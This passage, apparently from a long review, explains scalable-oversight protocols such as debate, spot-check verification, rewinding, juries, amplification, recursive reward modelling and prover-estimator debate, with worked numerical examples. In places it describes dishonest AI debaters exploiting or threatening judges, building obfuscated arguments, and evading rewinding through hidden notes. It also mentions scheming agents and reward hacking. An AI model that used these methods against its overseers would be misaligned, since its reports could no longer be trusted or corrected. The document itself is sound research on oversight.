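Dai's other objection was an analogy in which a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop, replaces the human. The debate is about whether a particular program T stops, and μ gives every program equal weight. The oracle's answers that bear on T concern only a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can change all of those answers. Alice then loses unless she can settle the question without the oracle. Dai noted that this assumes Bob chooses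 his rule after seeing the question, which he does in the version with Cliff.

The contract case has the same problem, since only a few of its thousand questions matter. One way to limit Bob is to change the protocol so that he must choose R before seeing the question and can't target the answers relevant to T. He would then need to know every human error in advance to correct the ones that matter. Another is to have μ cover only the questions that arise in debates about T, but then people would have to be right about nearly all the questions that skilled debaters choose to ask them, which is a much stronger assumption.

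### Replacing the opponent with spot checks

Irving's protocol lets a debate tolerate some wrong answers. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use the same kind of tolerance to remove one of the debaters. They object that debate needs two AI systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of the systems must be truthful. In their protocols, a single AI system, the prover, reports the result of a computation that consults an oracle, and the verifier checks a few of the oracle's answers.

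They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers it receives from the oracle change. This fraction is of the questions asked in that computation, while Irving's is over a distribution of questions in general.

The simplest protocol to follow uses cryptography:

1. The prover carries out the computation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. The prover can't change the list later without the fingerprint failing to match.
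2. The prover gives a short proof that this list leads to the claimed output. This step covers only the mechanical parts of the computation, so it needs no human.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks the human those questions.

If the claimed output is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong, because the computation would still give the correct output with fewer wrong answers. For ε = 1 per cent, a random check misses a wrong answer with probability at most 0.99, so n independent checks all miss with probability at most 0.99ⁿ. The verifier therefore needs 299 checks to catch a false output at least 95 per cent of the time, and 459 to catch it at least 99 per cent of the time, regardless of the length of the computation.

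Suppose a company has a thousand supply contracts and asks whether most of them require notice of price changes. If 700 do, a prover who falsely claims that the answer is no must misreport at least 200 contracts, a fifth of the total, and 14 independent random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. If the company asks about a single contract instead, one entry may decide the answer. If that is the only false entry among a thousand, 299 such checks have only about a 26 per cent chance of finding it.

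Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement, because an output that changes with a few human mistakes doesn't mean much. They suggest that many tasks could become more robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. Redundancy helps when a result depends on a few questions that the developer can identify and repeat often, but not when it depends on every question. If a thousand answers must all be right and a hundred people answer each question, changing about 50 of the 100,000 answers is enough to reverse one majority and so the result. That is one answer in 2,000, compared with one in 1,000 without repetition.

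Robustness also has to cover both people's mistakes and the false entries in the prover's list that spot checks miss. The checks compare the list with people's answers, so they can't detect people's mistakes. If people are wrong on half a per cent of a computation's questions and the computation tolerates 1 per cent, only half a per cent remains for missed false entries. Ruling out more false entries than that with the same confidence takes about twice as many checks as it would if people made no mistakes.

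### Without robustness

A protocol with a single prover needs some assumption of this kind. Chen and colleagues credit Barbara, Chiesa and Guan with proving that no single-prover interactive proof works for every computation and every oracle. As in the example of one unacceptable sentence among a million, this is because the verifier has to check every answer if the output depends on all of them and they follow no pattern.

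Chen and colleagues also show that the computation doesn't have to be robust if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a formula built from additions and multiplications with limited exponents. The prover commits to two polynomials, G for the questions in the computation and F for the answers. The verifier picks a random point u and checks with a single question that F(u) equals the oracle's answer to G(u). Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points (at most one in a million for degree 1,000 and a billion possible points), so the check almost certainly catches even a single false answer.

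A standard construction extends a database's stored entries to a polynomial, which gives values at points that correspond to no real entry. People can't supply such values, because the random point would generally correspond to something like a weighted mixture of questions about clauses 14, 31 and several hundred others, which a purchasing manager can't answer. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

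### Rewinding the prover

The fingerprint in the cryptographic protocol stops the prover from adjusting its answers to the checks. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) achieve this without cryptography in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. Their method relies on the verifier controlling the computer that runs the prover. Once the prover has worked out its list of answers, the verifier saves the prover's state and asks about one entry. The verifier restores that state before asking about the next entry, so the prover has no record of the other questions and can't adapt its answers to them.

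The computation must still be ε-robust. The verifier then asks the human a number of questions proportional to 1/ε, and a prover with unlimited computing power gets a false output accepted with probability at most one third. Five independent runs reduce this bound to about 0.4 per cent. After the verifier reads a description of the computation once, its remaining work depends mainly on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε. The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind, which is hard to prevent when the prover is an AI agent with access to files or a network.

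| Protocol | Required structure | Questions to the human | Guarantee holds against |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prover, no cryptography | ε-robust computation with d layers of dependent questions | about σd/ε, for a cheating chance of 2^−σ | any prover |
| One prover, with cryptography | ε-robust computation | about 1/ε | provers limited to polynomial time |
| One prover, with cryptography | low-degree polynomial oracle | 1 | provers limited to polynomial time |
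| One prover, with rewinding | ε-robust computation | about 1/ε | any prover the verifier can fully rewind |

The entries leave out constants and, in the first row, logarithmic factors.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits. In place of a human, they used an image classifier that guesses a digit from six visible pixels. The computation ran the classifier on many random selections of pixels from one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a particular digit. The largest computation queried the classifier about 67 million times, while the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries across all sizes. The verifier ran in about an eighth of the time direct evaluation took, but the prover took about 60 times as long.

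Guan and colleagues set the chance of accepting a false output at 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If the random checks account for all of that chance, 76 queries imply that around 30 per cent of the classifier's answers would have to change to alter the result. A vote over random views of one image is designed to have a margin of about that size. If changing 1 per cent of the answers were enough to alter the result, the same certainty would take about 2,760 queries, and with people as the oracle, a person would have to answer each one.

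### When an adversary chooses the questions

A developer could also use random checks to test the people themselves. If a person answers 299 questions drawn at random from a distribution and experts confirm every answer, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the person's error rate on that distribution is below 1 per cent.

Debaters, however, can influence which question the judge answers at the end of a debate, so it isn't a random draw. Suppose the contract gives rise to a thousand questions and the judge would get ten of them wrong. A dishonest debater who knows which ten, and can steer the dispute to any of them, can get a wrong answer every time. By the same arithmetic as for spot checks, if each question independently has a 1 per cent chance of a wrong answer, a debater who can choose among 299 questions has a 95 per cent chance of having at least one that the judge would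 get wrong. With 69 questions, the chance is 50 per cent.

The debater can find these questions without studying the judge, because training on the judge's verdicts rewards whatever persuades the judge. Bowkis and colleagues add that mistakes by AI systems are unlikely to resemble human mistakes. A test set of human-written arguments could therefore miss the questions the judge most often gets wrong.

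Debaters may also cause errors that no test of the judge would show. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes debaters who bribe or threaten the judge, and notes that this can work if the judge believes them, even if they could not follow through. A threatened judge may give a wrong answer to a question they would answer correctly in a test. This violates the assumptions of both Irving's model and the models of Chen and Guan, in which the answer depends only on the question.

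### Juries

Judge hacking means exploiting a judge's errors. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) is a theoretical paper on the problem. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a jury of diverse judges may reduce the risk.

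The benefit of a jury depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If one judge is wrong on 1 per cent of questions and three judges err independently, a majority of the three is wrong on about 0.03 per cent. For a contract with a thousand questions, a single judge gets about ten wrong, which a dishonest debater could exploit. With the three-judge jury, the chance that any such question exists is about one in four. Five independent judges reduce the error rate to about 0.001 per cent.

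If all the judges misread the same questions, adding more judges doesn't help on those questions. Suppose each judge is wrong on 1 per cent of questions and all judges share a fifth of those errors. Then the jury is wrong on at least 0.2 per cent of questions, however large it is, and a trained debater will look for those questions. On questions that most people tend to get wrong, a larger jury does worse. If each member independently has a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2 per cent.

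Voudouris and colleagues predicted that majority voting would preserve errors that most of the judges share. Carro and colleagues gave the same false belief to most of the AI judges on panels that ran on a single model, and saw this happen. Different models can share mistakes too. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten three-judge juries that five language models could form. The best jury was right 89.61 per cent of the time, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best single judge. A jury whose judges make different errors might do better, but to choose one, a developer would have to know which questions each judge gets wrong, which nobody knows when the system is in use.

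Voudouris and colleagues leave open how to weigh the jurors' confidence, how much diversity a jury needs, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to mix people with AI systems. They also argue that a jury should be robust on the worst claims a debater can reach. The jury experiments by Carro and colleagues don't test this, because their debaters argued for assigned statements and couldn't search for ones the jury would misjudge.

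## What recursive oversight asks at each level

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, unlike debate, also require people to divide the task and combine the results. A mistake at one level can become training data for the next.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes training a model X with the help of a human expert H. H asks X subquestions one at a time, up to a fixed number, and combines the answers. X is then trained to give the combined answer from the original question alone.

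At first X answers at random, so H gets only simple questions right, and X learns those. H can then rely on X for simple questions and answer slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn. A second model learns to imitate H's choices, so H doesn't have to take part in every cycle. Beth Barnes describes this process in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. One model imitates a person doing small tasks, the next imitates a person who can hand tasks to the first model, and eventually a single model stands in for a whole tree of people.

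Someone using this method on the supply contract doesn't have to read all 200 pages. Christiano and colleagues expect that people can often divide a question about a long document into smaller ones while reading only small parts of it. A purchasing manager might ask which clauses let the supplier change prices, what notice those clauses require, and whether anything overrides them.

The method's key assumption is that a person, H, can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy alone. This assumption is fairly weak, because even a small improvement gives X something to learn from. But H also has to define what counts as a good answer, since there is no outside measure. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. Copies of X can estimate costs and delays, but to combine those estimates H has to make a value judgement about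 how much money a shorter journey for one group of passengers is worth.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. X learned from 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the expert per puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. A hand-written program played the part of H, so, as they acknowledge, the results are no evidence about whether people can divide real tasks. The program also returned a question mark whenever the answers it received were inconsistent or inconclusive. A human expert would have to notice such answers unaided.

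### Recursive reward modelling

People can also judge finished work instead of composing answers. In reward modelling, a user rates an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains to score highly on the reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes applying this recursively. The user first trains an agent, A₁, on a task they can evaluate alone. A₁ then helps the user evaluate the work of a more capable agent, A₂, which helps evaluate A₃'s work, and so on.

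One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take the user too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistants by rating their work.

The proposal assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer may be as hard as finding it, but that asking for an explanation usually makes evaluation easier again. For example, the purchasing manager can't evaluate a bare claim that the supplier must give notice, but can look up the clause if the agent adds that clause 31 requires thirty days.

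The user must also divide the evaluation so that it covers everything that matters. If nobody assesses some aspect of the novel, training may push that aspect in any direction. Something similar happened in Atari experiments that Leike and colleagues describe. When an agent trained against a fixed reward model, the reward it received from the model rose while its actual game score collapsed.

As a remedy, Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation and another could look for omissions. The user would then have to recognise an important omission when an agent points it out, which is easier than thinking of it. With more levels, the user leaves more of the work to the assistants, and so also has to know how far to trust them. Leike and colleagues leave open whether an assistant's mistakes lead to larger ones in the next agent. They suggest that if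 training can keep errors bounded at every level, one could make an argument that covers the whole series of agents by induction, as in a proof about the natural numbers.

### Splitting, answering and combining

To split a question, a person has to know what could affect the answer. Suppose the purchasing manager doesn't know that a schedule at the back of a contract can override the main text, and so asks only about the numbered clauses. The conclusion can then be wrong even if X answers every question correctly. In a debate, the other side would have a reason to mention the schedule, but in basic amplification nobody is assigned to point out such omissions. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated X could eventually propose the subquestions itself, but H or a model of H would still have to judge whether they were good.

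To answer a part, a person has to understand it without seeing the rest of the argument. This was difficult in the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran between people, because debaters had only 250 characters for a claim and its supporting argument. In one debate, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floated in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water spills over only if the total displacement increases. As with the shifting definition of "price" in the contract, a judge who sees only one of these claims can't detect the change in meaning.

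The person combining the answers has to judge whether together they settle the question. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Checking each claim doesn't reveal the mistake, because it lies in the choice of claims.

### Errors in a tree of judgements

Suppose a person splits a question into ten subquestions and each of those into ten leaf questions. Answering the 100 leaf questions and combining answers eleven times takes 111 judgements. If each judgement is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all of them are right with probability 0.99¹¹¹, or about 33 per cent. A debate that follows one path down the same tree needs three judgements: the answer to a leaf question, whether that answer settles the subquestion above it, and whether the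 subquestion settles the main question. All three are right with probability 0.99³, or about 97 per cent. To reach 97 per cent for the whole tree, each judgement would have to be right about 99.97 per cent of the time.

The independence assumption matters much more for the tree than for the path. If errors always occurred together, for example because the person sometimes misunderstands the whole topic, all 111 judgements in the tree would be right 99 per cent of the time. If errors never occurred together, every tree could contain one. For the three judgements in the path, the chance that all are right ranges only from 97 to 99 per cent.

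The 33 per cent figure is too low when some errors don't change the final answer, as when the main question depends on a majority of the subquestions. In amplification, nobody has to make all 111 judgements at once, because X learns to answer the lower levels, though it can learn the errors too. In the puzzle experiments, X with help was slightly less accurate than X alone had been on problems one level shallower, because each correct answer required several correct answers from X.

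The 97 per cent figure for debate also depends on the debaters picking the right path. If one of the 100 leaf answers is false and the honest debater has to guess which, the debate reaches it only one time in a hundred. The 99 per cent reliability also has to hold for the questions debaters choose, which may be harder than average.

### Evaluating arguments one step at a time

In an early experiment, William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge a single step of an argument without seeing the rest, an approach they called factored evaluation. They wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether one step of an argument was plausible, without access to the review or the other steps. The researchers then used these judgements to decide whether the argument was valid.

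When the evaluation used only the main claim, it distinguished true from false claims no better than chance. With one or two levels of supporting argument, it did better than chance across a range of settings by finding implausible steps in the arguments for false claims. Ought concluded that the method can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones.

Since the claims alone provided no clues, the improvement must have come from the supporting steps. But the analysis was exploratory, and Ought warned that its methods had limitations. The researchers also supplied the steps, so participants didn't have to divide the arguments themselves. And film reviews are short enough for one person to read, so the experiment can't show what happens when nobody knows where an argument goes wrong.

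### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in 2019, in a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. Barnes, who was playing both sides, believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, under which faster-flowing water has lower pressure, to argue that the pressure and therefore the distance would differ. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

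A judge might still have preferred the argument about perpetual motion, but only by weighing two large arguments against each other. Barnes and colleagues doubt this would work in fields the judge doesn't understand, so they wanted the result to depend on one small claim that the judge could check.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, in further debates between people, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument. They had no remedy and thought the problem might seriously limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

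Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an especially clear example in their paper on prover-estimator debate. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, are given the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows them that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that it is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that efficiently. He has to guess, and Alice divides the range he picks into ten smaller ones. This repeats until the judge only has to check whether one particular number is a factor. The judge gets this right, but Alice almost certainly wins, because Bob is very unlikely to have reached a factor by guessing.

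This problem comes from the rules, which treat an argument as correct when the opponent can't show a flaw in it. Better judges would not solve it, because the judge already has the knowledge the protocol requires and makes no mistakes.

An argument can also contain many errors that are each too small to find. In another example from Barnes and colleagues, the debaters count how many numbers in a long range have some property, but they can only estimate the count for large ranges. Suppose Alice overstates the total by 16 and spreads the excess evenly. Each time Bob picks half of the range at random, he loses the chance to catch about half of the remaining errors. After four rounds about one error is left, and after ten there is probably none, which would make Alice's final claim true.

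Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by having Alice write out every step, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why writing out every step may be impossible. An AI system may be able to check a short form of an argument while the form that people can judge is far too long for any system to produce. The debaters would then have to explore only a small part of the long form, and natural ways of doing so allow obfuscated arguments again.

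### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, makes subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward, which is larger on average the more likely Bob considers her answer.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says whether Bob's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
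3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. If these imply a different probability for the claim from the one he gave earlier, Alice gains by having predicted the direction of the change and loses if she predicted the opposite.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and they repeat steps 2 and 3. At the last level, a human judges the subclaim. Alice again says in which direction Bob's probability is wrong, and gains or loses the difference between that probability and the human's answer.

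Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the claim is certainly false and that each subclaim is 90 per cent likely to be true. These statements are consistent because he also says that exactly one subclaim is false. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90 per cent is too low, the human confirms the subclaim nine times out of ten, and she gains 0.1 each time. One time in ten, the human rejects it and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. In ordinary recursive debate, where Bob has to find the false subclaim, she would win nine times out of ten.

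But Bob could also give these probabilities when all ten subclaims are true. He would then reject a true claim even though each probability was only 0.1 too low, and one human answer is hardly enough to distinguish the two cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε, however the errors depend on each other. This condition is equivalent to a fractional block sensitivity of at most ρ, so a claim that needs all ten of its subclaims is ρ-stable only if ρ is at least 10.

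The paper's July 2026 revision corrects this definition. The original used conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The revision instead limits the error in each subclaim's unconditional probability.

If Alice knows the right answers and a stable way to split the question, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) after d levels, whatever Bob does. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. If she answers some questions wrongly, Bob has a strategy that lowers her average reward roughly in proportion to how often she does so. This part of the guarantee doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest Alice, though it may make an honest one lose the debate.

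Bob needs computing power comparable to Alice's, but only up to a large factor. The bound on his work grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof that a suitable Bob exists uses a procedure that needs the true answers. Nobody could run that procedure in practice, so training would have to find him in some other way.

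The human still has to answer the last question correctly, and a mistake there matters a lot because each round is worth ρ times as much as the one before. Suppose ρ = 4, there are three levels, and Alice reaches a false claim that Bob has correctly given a probability of zero but the human accepts as true. She gains a full point, which is as much as an honest Alice can be sure of from 256 debates. Bob can prevent this by predicting the human's mistake, as an honest debater does in doubly-efficient debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name systematic human errors as a problem for future protocols to solve.

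### Subtasks that remain matters of judgement

Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree on some subtasks. These are "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for a good answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy, such as recognising a bus in a picture, but on others people's judgement is systematically flawed.

Their main example is a plan in which AI agents research the safety of their successors. Someone has to estimate how likely the next agent is to be scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. One subtask is to decide how relevant an experiment on a different model is to this estimate. A wrong decision could invalidate every safety assessment that cites the experiment. In the contract example, two lawyers could reasonably disagree about how clauses 14 and 31 fit together.

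Bowkis and colleagues still expect splitting to help where each part is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how far this holds for safety research. Easier parts may also not be enough. Suppose a person judges the whole question correctly 70 per cent of the time. If the answer requires ten independent parts that must all be right, the person has to judge each part correctly about 96.5 per cent of the time to match that. But if nine independent parts each bear on the same answer and a majority decides, judging each part correctly 70 per cent of the time gives the right answer about 90 per cent of the time, even though the parts are no easier than the whole. So the benefit of splitting depends on how the parts combine as well as on how hard they are.

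Combining the parts also requires knowing how their uncertainties are related. Suppose each of ten studies would miss a scheming agent 30 per cent of the time. If the studies are independent, all ten miss it about six times in a million. If they share an assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and all fail when it is, the chance that all ten miss the agent is at least one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues argue that current protocols have no satisfactory way to handle such related uncertainties. Prover-estimator debate lets Bob state how subclaims depend on each other, but it takes the rule for combining them as given. In a safety assessment, much of the disagreement is about that rule.

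Bowkis and colleagues propose testing whether splitting tasks helps by giving non-experts tasks that experts can judge reliably and measuring how much each protocol improves the non-experts' answers. This would test whether people can split a task, answer the subtasks and combine the answers in an unfamiliar field, but it would not cover subtasks on which experts disagree, because those have no agreed answer to compare with.

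## Whether the human can carry out the check

The theorems about debate treat people as a source of answers, which either count as correct by definition or have to be right often enough. Zhang and colleagues instead have the person carry out prescribed checks on an AI system's claim, such as comparing two times in a timetable. The claim is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks, and each check has a correct result, which the person may miss by misreading an entry or looking up the wrong one. Researchers can therefore count these errors without needing a wiser person's answers for comparison.

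This approach covers fewer questions because the truth or falsity of a claim must follow from fixed axioms and records, which excludes contested judgements. In the supply contract, it covers the claim that clause 1 includes the price list in the "commercial terms", but not the claim that clauses 14 and 31 are compatible if lawyers disagree about it.

### What the person brings and what they can ask

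The information state, i, is the finite collection of everything the person can use to evaluate the claim, including domain knowledge, instructions, records and tools. It stays fixed during the review. The history, h, is the dialogue so far.

Together, h and i determine the admissible challenges, C(h, i), which are the questions the person can ask at that point. A person can question a premise only after the AI has stated it, and can request a calculation only if i includes a way to check the result. A purchasing manager with a searchable copy of the contract can ask whether "commercial terms" appears outside clause 1, because a search will confirm the reply. With only a paper copy, the manager would have to read 200 pages to confirm it.

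The set can include useless questions, so it doesn't guarantee a good review. The protocol therefore separates evidence checks, which count towards acceptance, from questions that only clarify. A clarifying question can help the person decide where to look next, but it uses up one of the limited rounds they have energy for.

### False passes and slips

In Zhang and colleagues' running example, an AI system writes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the dialogue starts, the organiser lists every requirement. Each session must fit the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and two sessions that share a speaker or a room must not overlap. If a speaker called Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the schedule breaks a requirement and the claim is false.

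In each round the organiser draws a requirement at random and asks the AI for the relevant records and the comparison. The check passes if the cited records match the originals and the requirement holds. Suppose a small conference has three sessions in three rooms, and Lee speaks at two of them. This gives four requirements, three about availability and one about overlap. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one of the four fails, so a random draw has at least a one in four chance of exposing it. A correctly executed check therefore passes a false claim with probability at most 3/4, which is the false-pass bound, q. The bound holds whatever the AI answers, because the AI can't change the list or the records.

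The execution reliability, c, is a lower bound on the probability that the person carries out the check correctly. (Symbolic models of security protocols can also include fallible people, but they usually record only which slips are possible.) A check catches a false claim with probability at least c(1 − q), so it passes one with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

For q = 0.75 and c = 0.95, this is 0.7625. The formula assumes the worst case, in which a wrongly executed check always passes.

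The value of c must hold for every question and answer, whatever happened earlier in the dialogue. An average is not enough, because errors might cluster on the checks that matter. Suppose exactly one of 100 requirements on a list fails, and the organiser always misreads that one but no other. The organiser then carries out 99 per cent of random checks correctly but never finds the conflict. If c is only an average, the safe bound is q + (1 − c), which equals 1 in this case, so a passed check provides no evidence. For the earlier review of ten checks, where q is 0.5 and c is 0.9, a c that holds for every check lowers the worst-case pass rate for false claims from six in a thousand to about 2.5.

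### Turning passed checks into a decision

One passed check is weak evidence, so the person starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/(1 − c(1 − q)) after each passed check. The person accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable probability of accepting a false claim. The person rejects the claim if a check fails or the rounds run out, though running out of rounds doesn't mean that anyone found a fault.

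For the four-requirement schedule and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20 and each pass multiplies the value by about 1.31. The value is 19.7 after 11 passes and 25.9 after 12, so acceptance takes 12 passed checks, three times the number of requirements.

This controls false acceptance because the evidence value behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each check passing. If the claim is false, each dollar becomes 1.31 dollars with probability at most 0.7625 and is otherwise lost, so the gambler doesn't gain on average. This holds whatever happened in earlier rounds, so the AI can't improve its chances by adapting its answers, and the rounds need not be independent. If the gambler stops on reaching 20 dollars, and this happens with probability p, their average final wealth is at least 20p. That average can't exceed the one dollar they started with,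 so p is at most 1/20.

This is an instance of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville called the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). As *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains it, the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half. Because the inequality covers the whole series, the organiser can look at the evidence value after every check and stop at any point, as long as acceptance still requires reaching the threshold.

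The evidence value differs from the probability that the claim is true. Suppose only one in ten schedules from an AI system is free of conflicts. With 12 checks, the organiser might accept 3.9 per cent of the bad schedules and, as the next calculation shows, only 42 per cent of the good ones. About 45 per cent of the accepted schedules would contain a conflict.

### More checks, fewer acceptances

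Requiring 12 passes makes it hard for a true claim to succeed. Suppose that 98 per cent of the time the AI gives a response that is truthful, checkable and sufficient to pass. With c = 0.95, a round succeeds with probability 0.931, and all 12 succeed with probability 0.931¹², about 42 per cent.

| Passed checks required | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
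|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 81% |
| 6 | 20% | 65% |
| 9 | 9% | 53% |
| 12 | 4% | 42% |

The target for false claims sets a minimum number of checks, and the target for true claims sets a maximum. Zhang and colleagues call the numbers of checks that satisfy both the "certifiable effective region", and here it may be empty. An organiser who wants to accept at least 80 per cent of good schedules can require at most three checks, but keeping false acceptance below 5 per cent takes 12. To meet both targets, the AI and the organiser would together have to succeed in about 98 per cent of rounds instead of 93.

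Making each check more reliable is therefore often better than adding checks. If the organiser makes every comparison three times and takes the majority result, c rises from 95 to about 99.3 per cent, provided the slips are independent. Eleven checks are then enough, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim rises to about 74 per cent, but the work nearly triples.

Because the list is short, the organiser could instead check each of the four requirements once. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one of those checks should fail, and the organiser wrongly passes it at most 5 per cent of the time. A true claim passes all four with probability at least 0.931⁴, or 75 per cent. This meets the same target for false claims with a third of the checks that random sampling needs, because random sampling often repeats requirements already checked.

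Random checking quickly becomes impractical as the list of requirements grows. Zhang and colleagues consider a ten-session schedule with 100 requirements, ten on availability and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. With c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the organiser must see 332 passed checks to accept the schedule. If the organiser also wants to follow up suspicious answers, the protocol can reserve a fixed share of rounds for random checks and leave the rest free, provided the AI cannot tell which rounds are which. Only the random checks are guaranteed to provide evidence, so if they make up a fifth of the rounds, acceptance requires 1,663 passes. An organiser willing to do only 20 rounds would reject every schedule, including the good ones.

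Checking all 100 requirements once would take fewer rounds, but to accept 80 per cent of good schedules, the organiser and the AI would together still have to get about 99.8 per cent of the checks right. The claim that nothing in the contract overrides clause 31 is even harder to check. With a thousand clauses and c = 0.95, random checking would need over 3,000 passes, three times the work of reading every clause once.

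### Many small checks or one large one

Random checks work much better when a false claim shows up in a large share of them. Chen and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the computation is robust, meaning that a false output requires many wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues' second example, matrix multiplication, has this property for a different reason.

An AI system multiplies two 20-by-20 grids of numbers and reports the product. To check it, the person draws a random list of twenty zeros and ones, multiplies the second grid by the list, and multiplies the first grid by the result. They then multiply the reported product by the same list and compare the two outcomes. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying the two grids. If the reported product has a wrong entry in some column, switching the corresponding number in the list between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the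 outcomes, so they can't match for both values. At least half of all possible lists therefore expose the error, and q is 1/2 even if only one of the 400 entries is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues compare five of these checks with one full multiplication, using the same tools and total effort for both. They aim to accept at most 5 per cent of false claims and at least 90 per cent of true ones. They model c as rising with effort and expertise and falling with cognitive load, which is how much a person must understand, remember and combine to carry out a check. Each of the five small checks gets a fifth of the effort but is much less demanding.

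A person who does the full multiplication correctly will find every error, so its q is zero. Its c is only 93.8 per cent under the model, so the person may accept up to 6.2 per cent of false claims. The five small checks reduce that bound to 3.3 per cent and still accept at least 91.1 per cent of true claims. Four small checks would be too few to meet the target for false claims, and six would accept too few true ones. The five checks are therefore "certified", meaning that their calculated bounds meet both targets. The full multiplication is not certified, although its actual error rate might be low enough.

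A single check cannot bring the bound on false acceptance below 1 − c, because one slip is enough to let a false claim through. With several checks, a false claim must pass all of them. Doing the full multiplication twice would cut false acceptance to about 0.4 per cent, but would also lower true acceptance to 88 per cent.

The comparison depends on the cognitive load assigned to the full multiplication, which is assumed and has not been measured in people. If that load is halved, the full multiplication meets both targets, with bounds of 3.4 per cent for false claims and 96.6 per cent for true ones. The example also provides little evidence about dialogue, because the person's arithmetic tool recomputes everything and the AI's replies can only cause a correct product to fail the check. Without those replies, the five checks' guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims would rise from 91 to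 nearly 96 per cent.

More effort widens the range of lengths that work. In another example, each check has a q of 0.2 and the targets are 10 per cent for false claims and 80 per cent for true ones. A reviewer with 20 units of effort can meet both targets with two to four checks, and a reviewer with 180 units can meet them with two to ten. Ought's factored evaluation also divided a judgement into small steps, but did not model how often people carry out each step correctly.

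### Supplying q and c

The theorems combine q and c but don't provide values for either. For the schedule, q can be calculated because the list of requirements is complete and the records don't change. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot has no such list, so there is no obvious way to calculate the chance that the next question would expose a false claim. The schedule's records might also be wrong, in which case a check would confirm a mistake even if the human carried it out perfectly.

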